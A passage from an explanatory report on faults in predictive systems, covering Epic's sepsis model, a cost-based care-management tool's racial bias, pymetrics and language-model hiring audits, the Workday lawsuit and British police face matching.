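| With an alert and sepsis | 843 |
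| With sepsis but no alert | 1,709 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors also learned nothing new from many of the correct alerts, since only 183 of the patients the model identified had not received antibiotics promptly.

According to the review, a model this weak could stay in use because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge its error rate over thousands of patients.

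The two tests defined success differently, so the difference between 0.63 and Epic's figures doesn't isolate the effect of moving to a new hospital. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after that point. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical value. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported at the time that Epic disputed the study.

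The model's inputs also included antibiotics. An order for antibiotics is a shortcut in the same sense as the chest tube. It can raise the model's score and predicts the label well, but the higher score helps nobody because a doctor already suspects an infection.

A later study of nine hospitals gives better evidence of a shift between sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. In outside tests of this first version, AUCs have ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

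The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses a different kind of model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that the first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital, whereas hospitals train the second on their own patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The second performed better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

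The researchers also worked out what score each system would have to use as its alarm threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0 to 100) | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
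| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Even after local training, a score of 30 triggers an alarm in Michigan but not at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected, or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. The last column shows how many patients met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and before any blood count, when Epic considers the scores unreliable.

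Most alerts are still wrong, mainly because sepsis is rare. In Michigan's test, about 41 of every 1,000 visits involved sepsis, and the model caught 25 of them. It also wrongly flagged 163 of the other 959 (17%). To catch one patient who will develop sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff must deal with 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeated alerts reduces the total, but the remaining ones are no more accurate.

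The improvement can't be credited to local training alone, because Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, and all four systems used locally trained versions. Some of it could also come from a feedback loop, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor has ordered both. Wong, Currey and colleagues answer that sepsis rates did not change after the switch and that alerts from the first version were already in use, so the effect is probably small.

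They also checked for social bias. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in a group, but they otherwise found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity. They did not study whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 health care organisations still had the first.

### Cost in place of illness

The best-known case of racial bias in a medical model involved commercial software that ranks patients by predicted need. The software used no images, and Black patients were not underrepresented in its data. American health systems use such software to allocate limited places in programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The industry estimates that tools of this kind assess about 200 million people a year.

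In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that a widely used tool had given 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The tool did not receive patients' race. It automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for extra care and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could also enrol them.

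At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had worse-controlled diabetes, higher blood pressure and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same score, so the difference was not just due to how doctors recorded diagnoses.

The tool had learned to predict next year's medical costs, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the same level of illness, the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients. The researchers suggest possible causes, including lack of transport or time off work, mistrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors.

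Patients who cost the same to treat may not be equally sick. Suppose, using invented figures, that a health system spends $2,400 a year per illness on White patients and $1,900 on Black patients. A Black patient with the same annual cost as a White patient would then have more illnesses.

| | Illnesses | Spending per illness | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patient | 3.8 | $2,400 | $9,120 |
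| Black patient | 4.8 | $1,900 | $9,120 |

A perfect predictor of cost would give these two people the same score, so predicting cost more accurately would not have helped the Black patient. She is sicker, but the health system spent too little on her in the past, and the tool treats that low spending as a sign that she needs less care.

Obermeyer and colleagues first estimated the harm with a simulation. They replaced White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. People sometimes misread these figures as the share of Black patients who qualified. The cutoff selects 3% of patients, and about 12% of the records belonged to Black patients, so roughly 4.5% of Black patients qualified in a given year, and nearly 12% would have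 qualified after the swaps.

The simulation used knowledge of patients' actual health, which no predictor has in advance. A more realistic experiment compared three new models trained on the same kind of data that differed only in the target they predicted. The last column below applies the same rough arithmetic.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% | Black patients who would qualify |
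|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% | 5.3% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% | 6.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the number of Black patients who would get help. It made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones.

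Human review did little to correct the scores. Of the people who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. If doctors had picked the patients whom the illness model ranked as sickest within each band of scores, the figure would have been 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new prediction target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this on existing records, and the new version had not yet reached hospitals when the researchers published. An index based on recorded illnesses can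 still miss people who have few diagnoses because they rarely see a doctor.

The case supports the claim that models can reinforce an existing disadvantage, since people who had received less care were then less likely to be offered more. The manufacturer chose cost as the target, and many patients don't know that such tools exist. It had a reason for the choice, because the programmes exist partly to save money. Others in the industry made the same choice, and a professional body of actuaries judged the ten most popular tools by how well they predicted cost. Nobody appears to have intended the result, and the tool was sound by the industry's usual test.

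### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Fault | Example | A test that can reveal it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | A hospital's scanner predicts pneumonia | Test on patients for whom the clue is missing or misleading | Balance the training data so that the clue predicts nothing, or penalise the model for encoding it |
| Shift between sites | A sepsis score means different things in different hospitals | Test on recent local patients, group by group | Retrain or reset the threshold locally, and keep checking |
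| Badly chosen target | Cost stands in for illness | Compare the scores with a separate measure of need | Predict something closer to what the programme is for |

Applying the wrong remedy can waste effort or make things worse. Local retraining helps with a shift, but it would not have fixed the care-management tool. The first of the three new models predicted total cost from the hospital's own data, and only 14.1% of its top group were Black. Testing at more hospitals would not have exposed the bias either if the testers had compared predicted cost with actual cost. Retraining at Mount Sinai would let a pneumonia model learn which ward has which scanner.

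One system can have all of these faults. Epic's first sepsis model was trained on billing codes, could rely on doctors' own orders to predict sepsis, and performed very differently from one hospital to another. A single AUC does not show how much each fault contributed.

Checking a model's target for bias need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method called AEquity. The paper reports that, with records from 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, AEquity could detect the bias in using cost as a measure of illness and help choose a fairer target. People still have to suggest the alternative targets and collect the records to compare them.

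### Advice from language models

Patients and clinics now also ask language models medical questions. The input is the patient's words instead of a scan or a billing record, and two people with the same symptoms may describe them very differently. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) notes that language models handle slang and misspellings better than older software, but irrelevant details can mislead them. It cites work in which ChatGPT gave such details too much weight when they appeared in the history of the patient's illness, but they had no effect elsewhere.

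*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares models with clinicians on three decisions: whether a patient can manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they need further resources. The researchers changed the patient's gender, the writing style or the text format, while keeping the clinical content as constant as they could. The models' advice changed more than the clinicians' did when gender or style changed. Changes in format are harder to interpret because turning a case into a summary or a conversation can hide medical details, which may make different advice reasonable.

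Also in 2025, Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues added typing errors, extra spaces, and uncertain or dramatic phrases to patients' messages. Four language models became more likely to tell patients to look after themselves at home, including some who needed to see a doctor. The models gave this mistaken advice to women more often than to men. An average accuracy score can hide this change because it counts an unnecessary appointment and a missed illness as one error each.

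The problem persists in more recent work. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tested five language models on the same three decisions. Gender cues made little difference to the clinicians' accuracy, but the models' results varied more, and by different amounts in different models. Unlike the other models, MedGemma, which was built for medicine, was affected less by a changed tone than by changed gender cues. Changing the tone shifted its accuracy by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and raised it in three of the six combinations of tone and decision. Changing the gender cues lowered its accuracy by 3.3 points.

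The gender results are more reliable than the tone results. The researchers had messages with altered tone for only two of their collections of cases, but compared them with an average over all the collections, so some of the apparent effect of tone may come from differences in how hard the cases were. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare each altered message with its own original, and count separately the patients the model wrongly sent to a clinic and those it wrongly kept at home.

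## Algorithms and language models that screen job applicants

Employers rarely learn how well the applicants they rejected would have done the job, whereas hospitals usually find out later which patients had sepsis. Hiring software can therefore make mistakes for years without anyone noticing. The software is also hard to study from outside. Researchers have long sent employers invented résumés and counted the replies, but they can't tell from a reply what the software contributed.

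*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the software's decisions using records from pymetrics, a vendor that uses online games to screen applicants for other companies. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics' agreement with the researchers allowed it to remove confidential business information from the paper but not to veto the findings.

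### Looking for people like the current staff

Pymetrics has 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trains a classifier using at least 50 players who already do the job for that client as positive examples and random profiles from the pymetrics database as negative examples. The classifier scores each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5.

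On average, it recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. The researchers treat the rest as rejected, because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read. The researchers could not see whom the employers interviewed or hired.

The labels record only whether someone works for the client. An employee who is bad at the job is still a positive example, and the random profiles used as negative examples may include people who would be excellent at it. If a bank's analysts are mostly in their twenties and react quickly in the games, the classifier will favor fast reactions whether or not the job requires them. It uses resemblance to current staff as a proxy for ability, much as the care-management tool used cost as a proxy for illness. If the bank has mostly hired from one social group, any style of play that is more common in that group can raise an applicant's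 score, even though the model receives no names or races.

pymetrics tried to prevent this by debiasing each model before use. In a study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that their training did include a constraint against favouring one group too strongly.

### The four-fifths rule

US regulators have a standard test for unequal selection. It compares each group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who pass) with that of the group that does best:

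impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

A ratio below 0.8 suggests what the law calls adverse impact, and this cutoff is known as the four-fifths rule. The gap must also be too large to put down to chance. With selection rates s₁ and s₂ among n₁ and n₂ applicants, and a combined rate p, the size of

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

must be at least 1.96. Failing the test can start an investigation but doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to show that the selection method is necessary for the job.

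The result depends on which applications go into the calculation. In this invented example, a vendor screens 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants for two positions.

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 360 of 400 (90%) | 420 of 600 (70%) | 0.78 |
| Finance | 240 of 600 (40%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 0.90 |

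Both positions fail the rule, with z at about 7.5 for the warehouse and 3.2 for finance, yet the pooled figures pass easily. More of the Black applicants applied to the warehouse, where most applicants are recommended, and this raises their overall rate. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the research team, describes another way this can happen. A tool could favour Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavour them for finance jobs, so the two gaps cancel out in the pooled figures.

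pymetrics had published pooled figures, and these passed. Bommasani and colleagues got similar pooled results from their data, with an impact ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants. They then tested each position separately, because US guidelines apply the rule job by job.

| Group | Recommended overall | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
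|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

These counts are corrected for the likelihood that some of several hundred positions would fail by chance. Without that correction, 136 positions fail for Black applicants. Failures were more common among computing and mathematical positions (16.7%) than among sales positions (3.1%).

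Among Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group, as did 18.5% of Asian applicants. If Black and Asian applicants had been recommended for those positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people (7.5% of all their applications) and 29,320 from Asian people (3.8%) would have gone forward.

The number of failures also depends on how finely the applicants are divided. When the team split each racial group by gender, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of this increase comes from having more and smaller groups, because the highest selection rate among them will usually be higher, and more of the other groups then fall below four-fifths of it. Gender alone made little difference, with 17 positions failing for women and one for men.

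A distribution shift may explain why models that pymetrics had debiased still failed. A model can treat groups equally on the profiles that engineers used to check it but unequally on the people who actually apply, just as X-ray networks that were fair in Boston became unfair elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues could not test this or any other cause because they could not see how pymetrics developed its models.

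### Rejected everywhere

A shared vendor creates another problem, which can affect people of any group. Suppose two employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, someone who applies to both has a 25% chance of being rejected by both. If they use the same model and the same game results, they reject the same people, and the chance rises to 50% even though neither employer has become stricter.

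Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when someone fails at every position they apply to. Their baseline is the rate that independent decisions would produce. If the positions reject shares r₁, r₂, …, rₖ of their applicants, then

baseline rate = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

For every number of applications, systemic rejection was more common than it would be if positions made their decisions independently. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by all four. If each position independently rejected half its applicants, the figure would be about 6%. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected by all ten, compared with about 0.1% under the same assumption. The result for four positions is firmer because it covers 35,712 people. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4% is about 20 people.

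Identical models explain little of this. The team found 42 models that served more than one employer, but few people applied to two positions with the same model. A more likely reason is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 12 of the games are the same for every position. Someone who plays badly once may therefore get low scores from many different models for about 11 months.

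To find out whether ordinary hiring produces the same pattern, Bommasani and colleagues used data from the largest experiment with invented résumés, in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Bommasani's team treated résumés with the same name and personal details as one person's, and counted how often that person got no callbacks.

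| Applications | Invented applicants | No callbacks, if employers decide independently | No callbacks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 405 | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Here the results were close to what independence would predict, and a statistical test found no significant difference. The researchers conclude that the extra rejections at pymetrics may be specific to having one vendor assess everybody.

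That comparison can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect of real differences between applicants. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree about who was weak. Real applicants differ in ability, and employers who judged them separately but competently would still reject many of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality, and that this limits their finding on systemic rejection. The lack of such a measure does not affect their finding on adverse impact, which doesn't require one.

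A simulation by pymetrics gives some idea of how much applicants can gain by applying more widely. An employer can't say what it would have decided about someone who never applied, but pymetrics can run any applicant's stored game results through any of its models. It did this for a random sample of applicants and got usable results for 939 people and 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each person, so by pymetrics's own standard, nobody in the sample was unsuited to every job.

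Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with a model the person had really faced, assuming that people screened by the same model look for similar work. This gave an average of 145 models per person. The researchers then drew some of these at random and checked how often a person failed them all. The rate fell below 0.1% at 25 applications, but 10 would have been enough if the models' decisions were independent. A model's recommendation only gets the application in front of a recruiter.

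The figures on race are incomplete because 60% of applicants did not report theirs. The team left out positions where too few applicants did, and expects the true adverse impact to be higher. The figures could instead overstate it if people who report their race perform differently in the games from people who don't. The team also had no records of job performance, so the study can't show whether the models picked good employees.

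### When language models read résumés

Many employers now use language models to read job applications. Researchers can test these models without an employer's permission, usually by changing only the name on a résumé. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan applied this method to systems that match résumés to job descriptions by comparing their vectors. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises their finding that the systems favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons and that Black men fared worst.

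Later tests of chatbots have had quite different results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) created pairs of candidates for 6,006 real job postings, with only the names differing within each pair. They asked 14 models whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. In total, 24,024 pairs compared Black and white names, and 48,048 compared men's and women's names. The table shows results for six of the models.

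| Model | White minus Black callback rate, in points | Male minus female callback rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | no clear gap |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | no clear gap | no clear gap |

The oldest model favored white and male names. Its gap of 2.12 points is larger than the 1.6 points that Kline and colleagues measured at real employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favored Black names and four showed no clear gap. Of the 12 newer models tested for gender, ten favored women.

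Most of these gaps are small. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the rest, it chose only the white candidate 953 times and only the Black candidate 443 times, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of all pairs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 85% that Wilson and Caliskan reported, which measures how often a system favoured one group but not by how much. A system could favour white names in most comparisons by margins too small to change who gets an interview. The two studies also tested different kinds of system, so the year of release may not be the only reason their results differ.

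*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes David Rozado's test of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favored women. It also describes a study in which job advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT's evaluations of candidates followed the same gendered language.

Averages can hide differences in how a model treats subgroups of applicants. *Linguistic Triggers* cites an audit by An and colleagues (2025) that used more than 360,000 randomised résumés. Leading models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored Black men lower and Black women higher, so an average across both could look like fair treatment of Black applicants. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) found little discrimination on average when a model matched freelancers to projects, but the model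 weighed the same evidence of skill differently depending on the combination of groups a freelancer belonged to.

The bias a test finds can also depend on the prompt. Awesome Capital (2025) reposted a news report about models that seemed neutral until researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models then preferred Black and female applicants, with 12% differences in interview rates. An employer that tested such a model with a bare prompt would have missed this bias. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences between groups in how often Gemma and Llama models hired people, but the internal signals behind the decisions differed.

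People who screen résumés may not correct a model's biased recommendations. *Linguistic Triggers* describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with the help of simulated models whose recommendations favored certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### Do models only reproduce their data?

These results are evidence against the simple claim that models inherit society's prejudices. If a model's decisions only reflected the text it learned from, newer models should have kept the preference for white and male names, because web text didn't change enough between 2023 and 2024 to reverse it. Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training caused the reversal. Their evidence is indirect because they compared finished models, and their only model from 2023 had also gone through post-training. The newer models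 also differed from it in training methods, data and size.

Language models may still have the stereotypes they acquired early in pre-training. Those that rate people with Black names as more hireable still penalise African American English. Post-training seems to have taught the models how to treat a name on a résumé, which is also what auditors usually test. A preference for Black or female names is still a social bias by this report's definition, because the task gives no reason for it.

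In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) provide better evidence about post-training by testing ten open models before and after it. They used data from real job advertisements and career profiles to create vacancies in 76 occupations, with two candidates for each. They changed one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest every combination of Black or white, male or female, and under 35 or over 45. They gave each model every version 20 times, with the candidates in both orders, for a total of 121,600 decisions per model.

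Post-training made the models better at picking candidates whose skills and experience matched the job. It also made them 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, a change seen in eight of the ten models. Developers who try to remove biases about race and gender may be adding, or at least overlooking, one about age. The team could examine the stages of post-training separately in only one family of models. In that family, the age bias and the largest improvement in matching candidates' skills to the job both came from the stage that trains a model on example answers.

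The models also agreed with each other more after post-training. The share of cases in which all ten rejected the same candidate rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Depending on the candidate's race, gender and age, the later figure ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, and age accounted for most of the difference. So employers could reject the same people even if they bought their models from ten different companies. As with pymetrics, agreement is not in itself a fault. If one of two candidates is clearly better, ten competent models should all choose that one, and Bone and colleagues think that skills and education explain most of the increase. The unequal rates are harder to defend, because they come from eight versions of the same candidate that differed only in the signals of race, gender and age.

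### Biases that form during use

A model can also acquire a bias that was in none of its training data. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago had models play a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The player fills 40 vacancies in an imaginary city, for jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. Each vacancy has one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. After each choice, the player learns whether the hire succeeded. Every hire has a 90% chance of success, whatever the group or job, but the player doesn't know this.

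Suppose a model hires a Tufa as its first doctor. The hire will probably succeed, so the model hires another Tufa for the next doctor's job, and soon its records contain many successful Tufa doctors and no Weki doctors. The model has produced its own one-sided dataset, as the invented bank did when it stopped lending to people who had moved.

To measure the result, Wu and colleagues sorted the jobs into four types and worked out how evenly each group was spread over them. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a group's hires in each type, then

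stratification = 2 + average over the groups of ( p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄ )

where a share of zero adds nothing. If every group is spread evenly, each term is 0.25 × (−2), or −0.5, and the score is 0. If each group has only two types of job, in equal numbers, the score is 1. If each group has only one type, it is 2.

| Who chose | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
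| People | 0.84 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without step-by-step reasoning | 1.79 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs per game, too few to spread out perfectly. The groups that ended up as doctors or janitors varied from one game to the next, so the models' choices mostly didn't come from associations with the invented names. Newer and larger models divided the groups more sharply than older ones from the same family, even though they did better on BBQ, the benchmark of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. All the models tested are now at least a generation old.

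In this version of the game, every choice has the same chance of success, so the player loses nothing by sticking with what worked. A model told only to maximise successful hires has no reason to spread the jobs around. Wu and colleagues therefore ran another version in which the groups differed. Each group was best at one type of job, with a 90% chance of success, and worst at another, with 75%. Afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the best group for a type of job only 26.3% of the time, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing among four. This is weaker evidence about the models than it seems, because there were 16 combinations of group and job type. Even a player who tried them all equally would see each one only two or three times in 40 rounds, which is too few to tell 90% from 75%. Doubling the number of rounds did not help, but five tries per combination is still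 very few.

Adding a reward for diversity to the prompt was the most effective remedy, and it led almost all the models to divide the groups less than random choice would. Asking them to be fair helped less. In a similar game about where to settle refugees, telling the models each person's age and education lowered stratification by 0.70 on average, while hair colour and tattoos lowered it by 0.42. Real applications contain much more than a group label, so stratification would probably be weaker in actual hiring. Employers also rarely learn right away whether a hire has worked out. A model with a long-term memory of its past decisions would come closest to the conditions of the game.

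In this experiment, the model could act and see the results, which a closed dataset does not allow, yet it still formed a false picture of the groups. This complicates the idea that models are biased because they learn from closed datasets. The ability to gather new data helps only if the model tries options whose results it doesn't already know.

### Audits, lawsuits and changing rules

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports penalties of up to $1,500 a day per violation, but also a December 2025 audit in which the state comptroller criticized the law's enforcement. Employers can largely decide whether the law covers them. Bommasani and colleagues point to another weakness, in the city's guidance, where the example of a vendor's audit appears to merge data from several employers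 before calculating impact ratios, the same method that hid the failures at pymetrics.

The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, which places duties on both the companies that supply it and the employers that use it. Bommasani and colleagues give August 2, 2026 as the date these duties begin. The original law set that date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

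In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows claims based on disparate impact, which occurs when a practice harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it. According to Pinto Brown PLLC's *Federal Court Grants Class Certification in Workday AI Case*, an executive order that President Trump signed in April 2025 directs federal agencies to stop enforcement based on this theory. Applicants can still sue, because an executive order can't repeal a law.

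The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, also plans to withdraw its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. National Law Review reports that the agency expected to take final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, but had not yet issued a final rule at the time of writing. In July 2026, the agency proposed ending larger companies' annual reports on the race and sex of their workforce (EEOC, 2026). Seyfarth, a law firm, notes that these reports remain compulsory until the agency has considered public comments and issued a final rule. Bommasani and colleagues had named the reports as one of the few sources for monitoring employers, although they can't show whether several employers rejected the same person.

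The most important US lawsuit is against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley alleges that its recommendation system discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer, but he argues that it acted as the employers' agent. The court let the case continue in July 2024, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In May 2025, it allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) stresses that the bar for this step is low. In July 2026, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

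More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, Workday asked the court to break up this group and to reject wider claims about race, sex, age and disability, which could cover millions of applicants. The company argues that employers made the decisions, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. That comparison shows little, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. Comparing callback rates by age for similar applicants, with and without the features, would help, but Workday says the data the two sides exchanged do not include age. The court has not ruled on whether the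 software discriminated, and the judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

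## Face matching by British police

Like Workday, British police say that people make the decisions. Their face-matching software produces possible matches for a suspect, and trained officers decide whether to accept them. The public record is fuller here than in the hiring cases because an independent laboratory measured the software's errors for each demographic group, and journalists obtained police documents about what happened next.

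### From guessing gender to matching faces

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how accurately commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii labelled people as male or female in photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. For lighter-skinned men, the error rates were at most 0.8%. For darker-skinned women, they were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Megvii and 34.7% for IBM. Megvii's system did no worse on darker-skinned men (0.7%) than on lighter-skinned men (0.8%), so skin tone was not the only factor.

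These figures are for gender classifiers, which put every face into one of two categories. People often cite the figures against police face recognition, but police use face matchers, which compare two photographs and estimate whether they show the same person. A matcher's most harmful mistake is therefore to confuse two individuals. A system could do well at one task and badly at the other.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-matching algorithms in 2019, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False positives, in which an algorithm matches two different people, were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. Rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. The large differences in false positives came mostly from one-to-one comparisons, like those at a passport gate. When algorithms searched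 a large collection for one face, as police do, a few showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

Large gaps still turn up in recent tests. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face comparison software, cites a result in which the best-performing system as of March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. That figure compares two very different groups, and a ratio alone doesn't show whether either rate is high enough to matter.

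### How a search works

A face-matching network learns from photographs of a large number of people, with many photographs of each person. Training adjusts the network until it assigns similar vectors to pictures of the same person and dissimilar vectors to pictures of different people. The trained network can compare faces that were not in its training data.

Police use such a network to search the Police National Database, which all UK forces share. The database holds about 19 million custody photographs, the pictures police take of people they detain, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory test. An operator submits a "probe" image of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, a doorbell or social media. The software, made by the German company Cognitec, scores each stored photograph for similarity to the probe. It discards those below a set threshold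 and lists the rest, best match first. The operator looks through the candidates and passes any convincing one to an investigator, who must find other evidence before acting.

Suppose the three people in the database most similar to the suspect score 0.93, 0.84 and 0.78. A threshold of 0.9 gives the operator one candidate, 0.8 gives two and 0.75 gives all three. If the suspect has never been in custody, every candidate is wrong.

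Forces made 3,360 of these searches in 2014 and nearly 20,000 in 2021, as reported by Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*. After an upgrade to the algorithm, the number rose to 85,000 in 2022. CaraComp gives the police inspectorate's latest figure, 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026. ("Retrospective" distinguishes them from live cameras, which scan passers-by for wanted people.)

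### What the laboratory measured

Testers describe a search system by two rates:

true positive identification rate = searches that list the right person / searches for people who are in the database

false positive identification rate = searches that list anybody / searches for people who are not in the database

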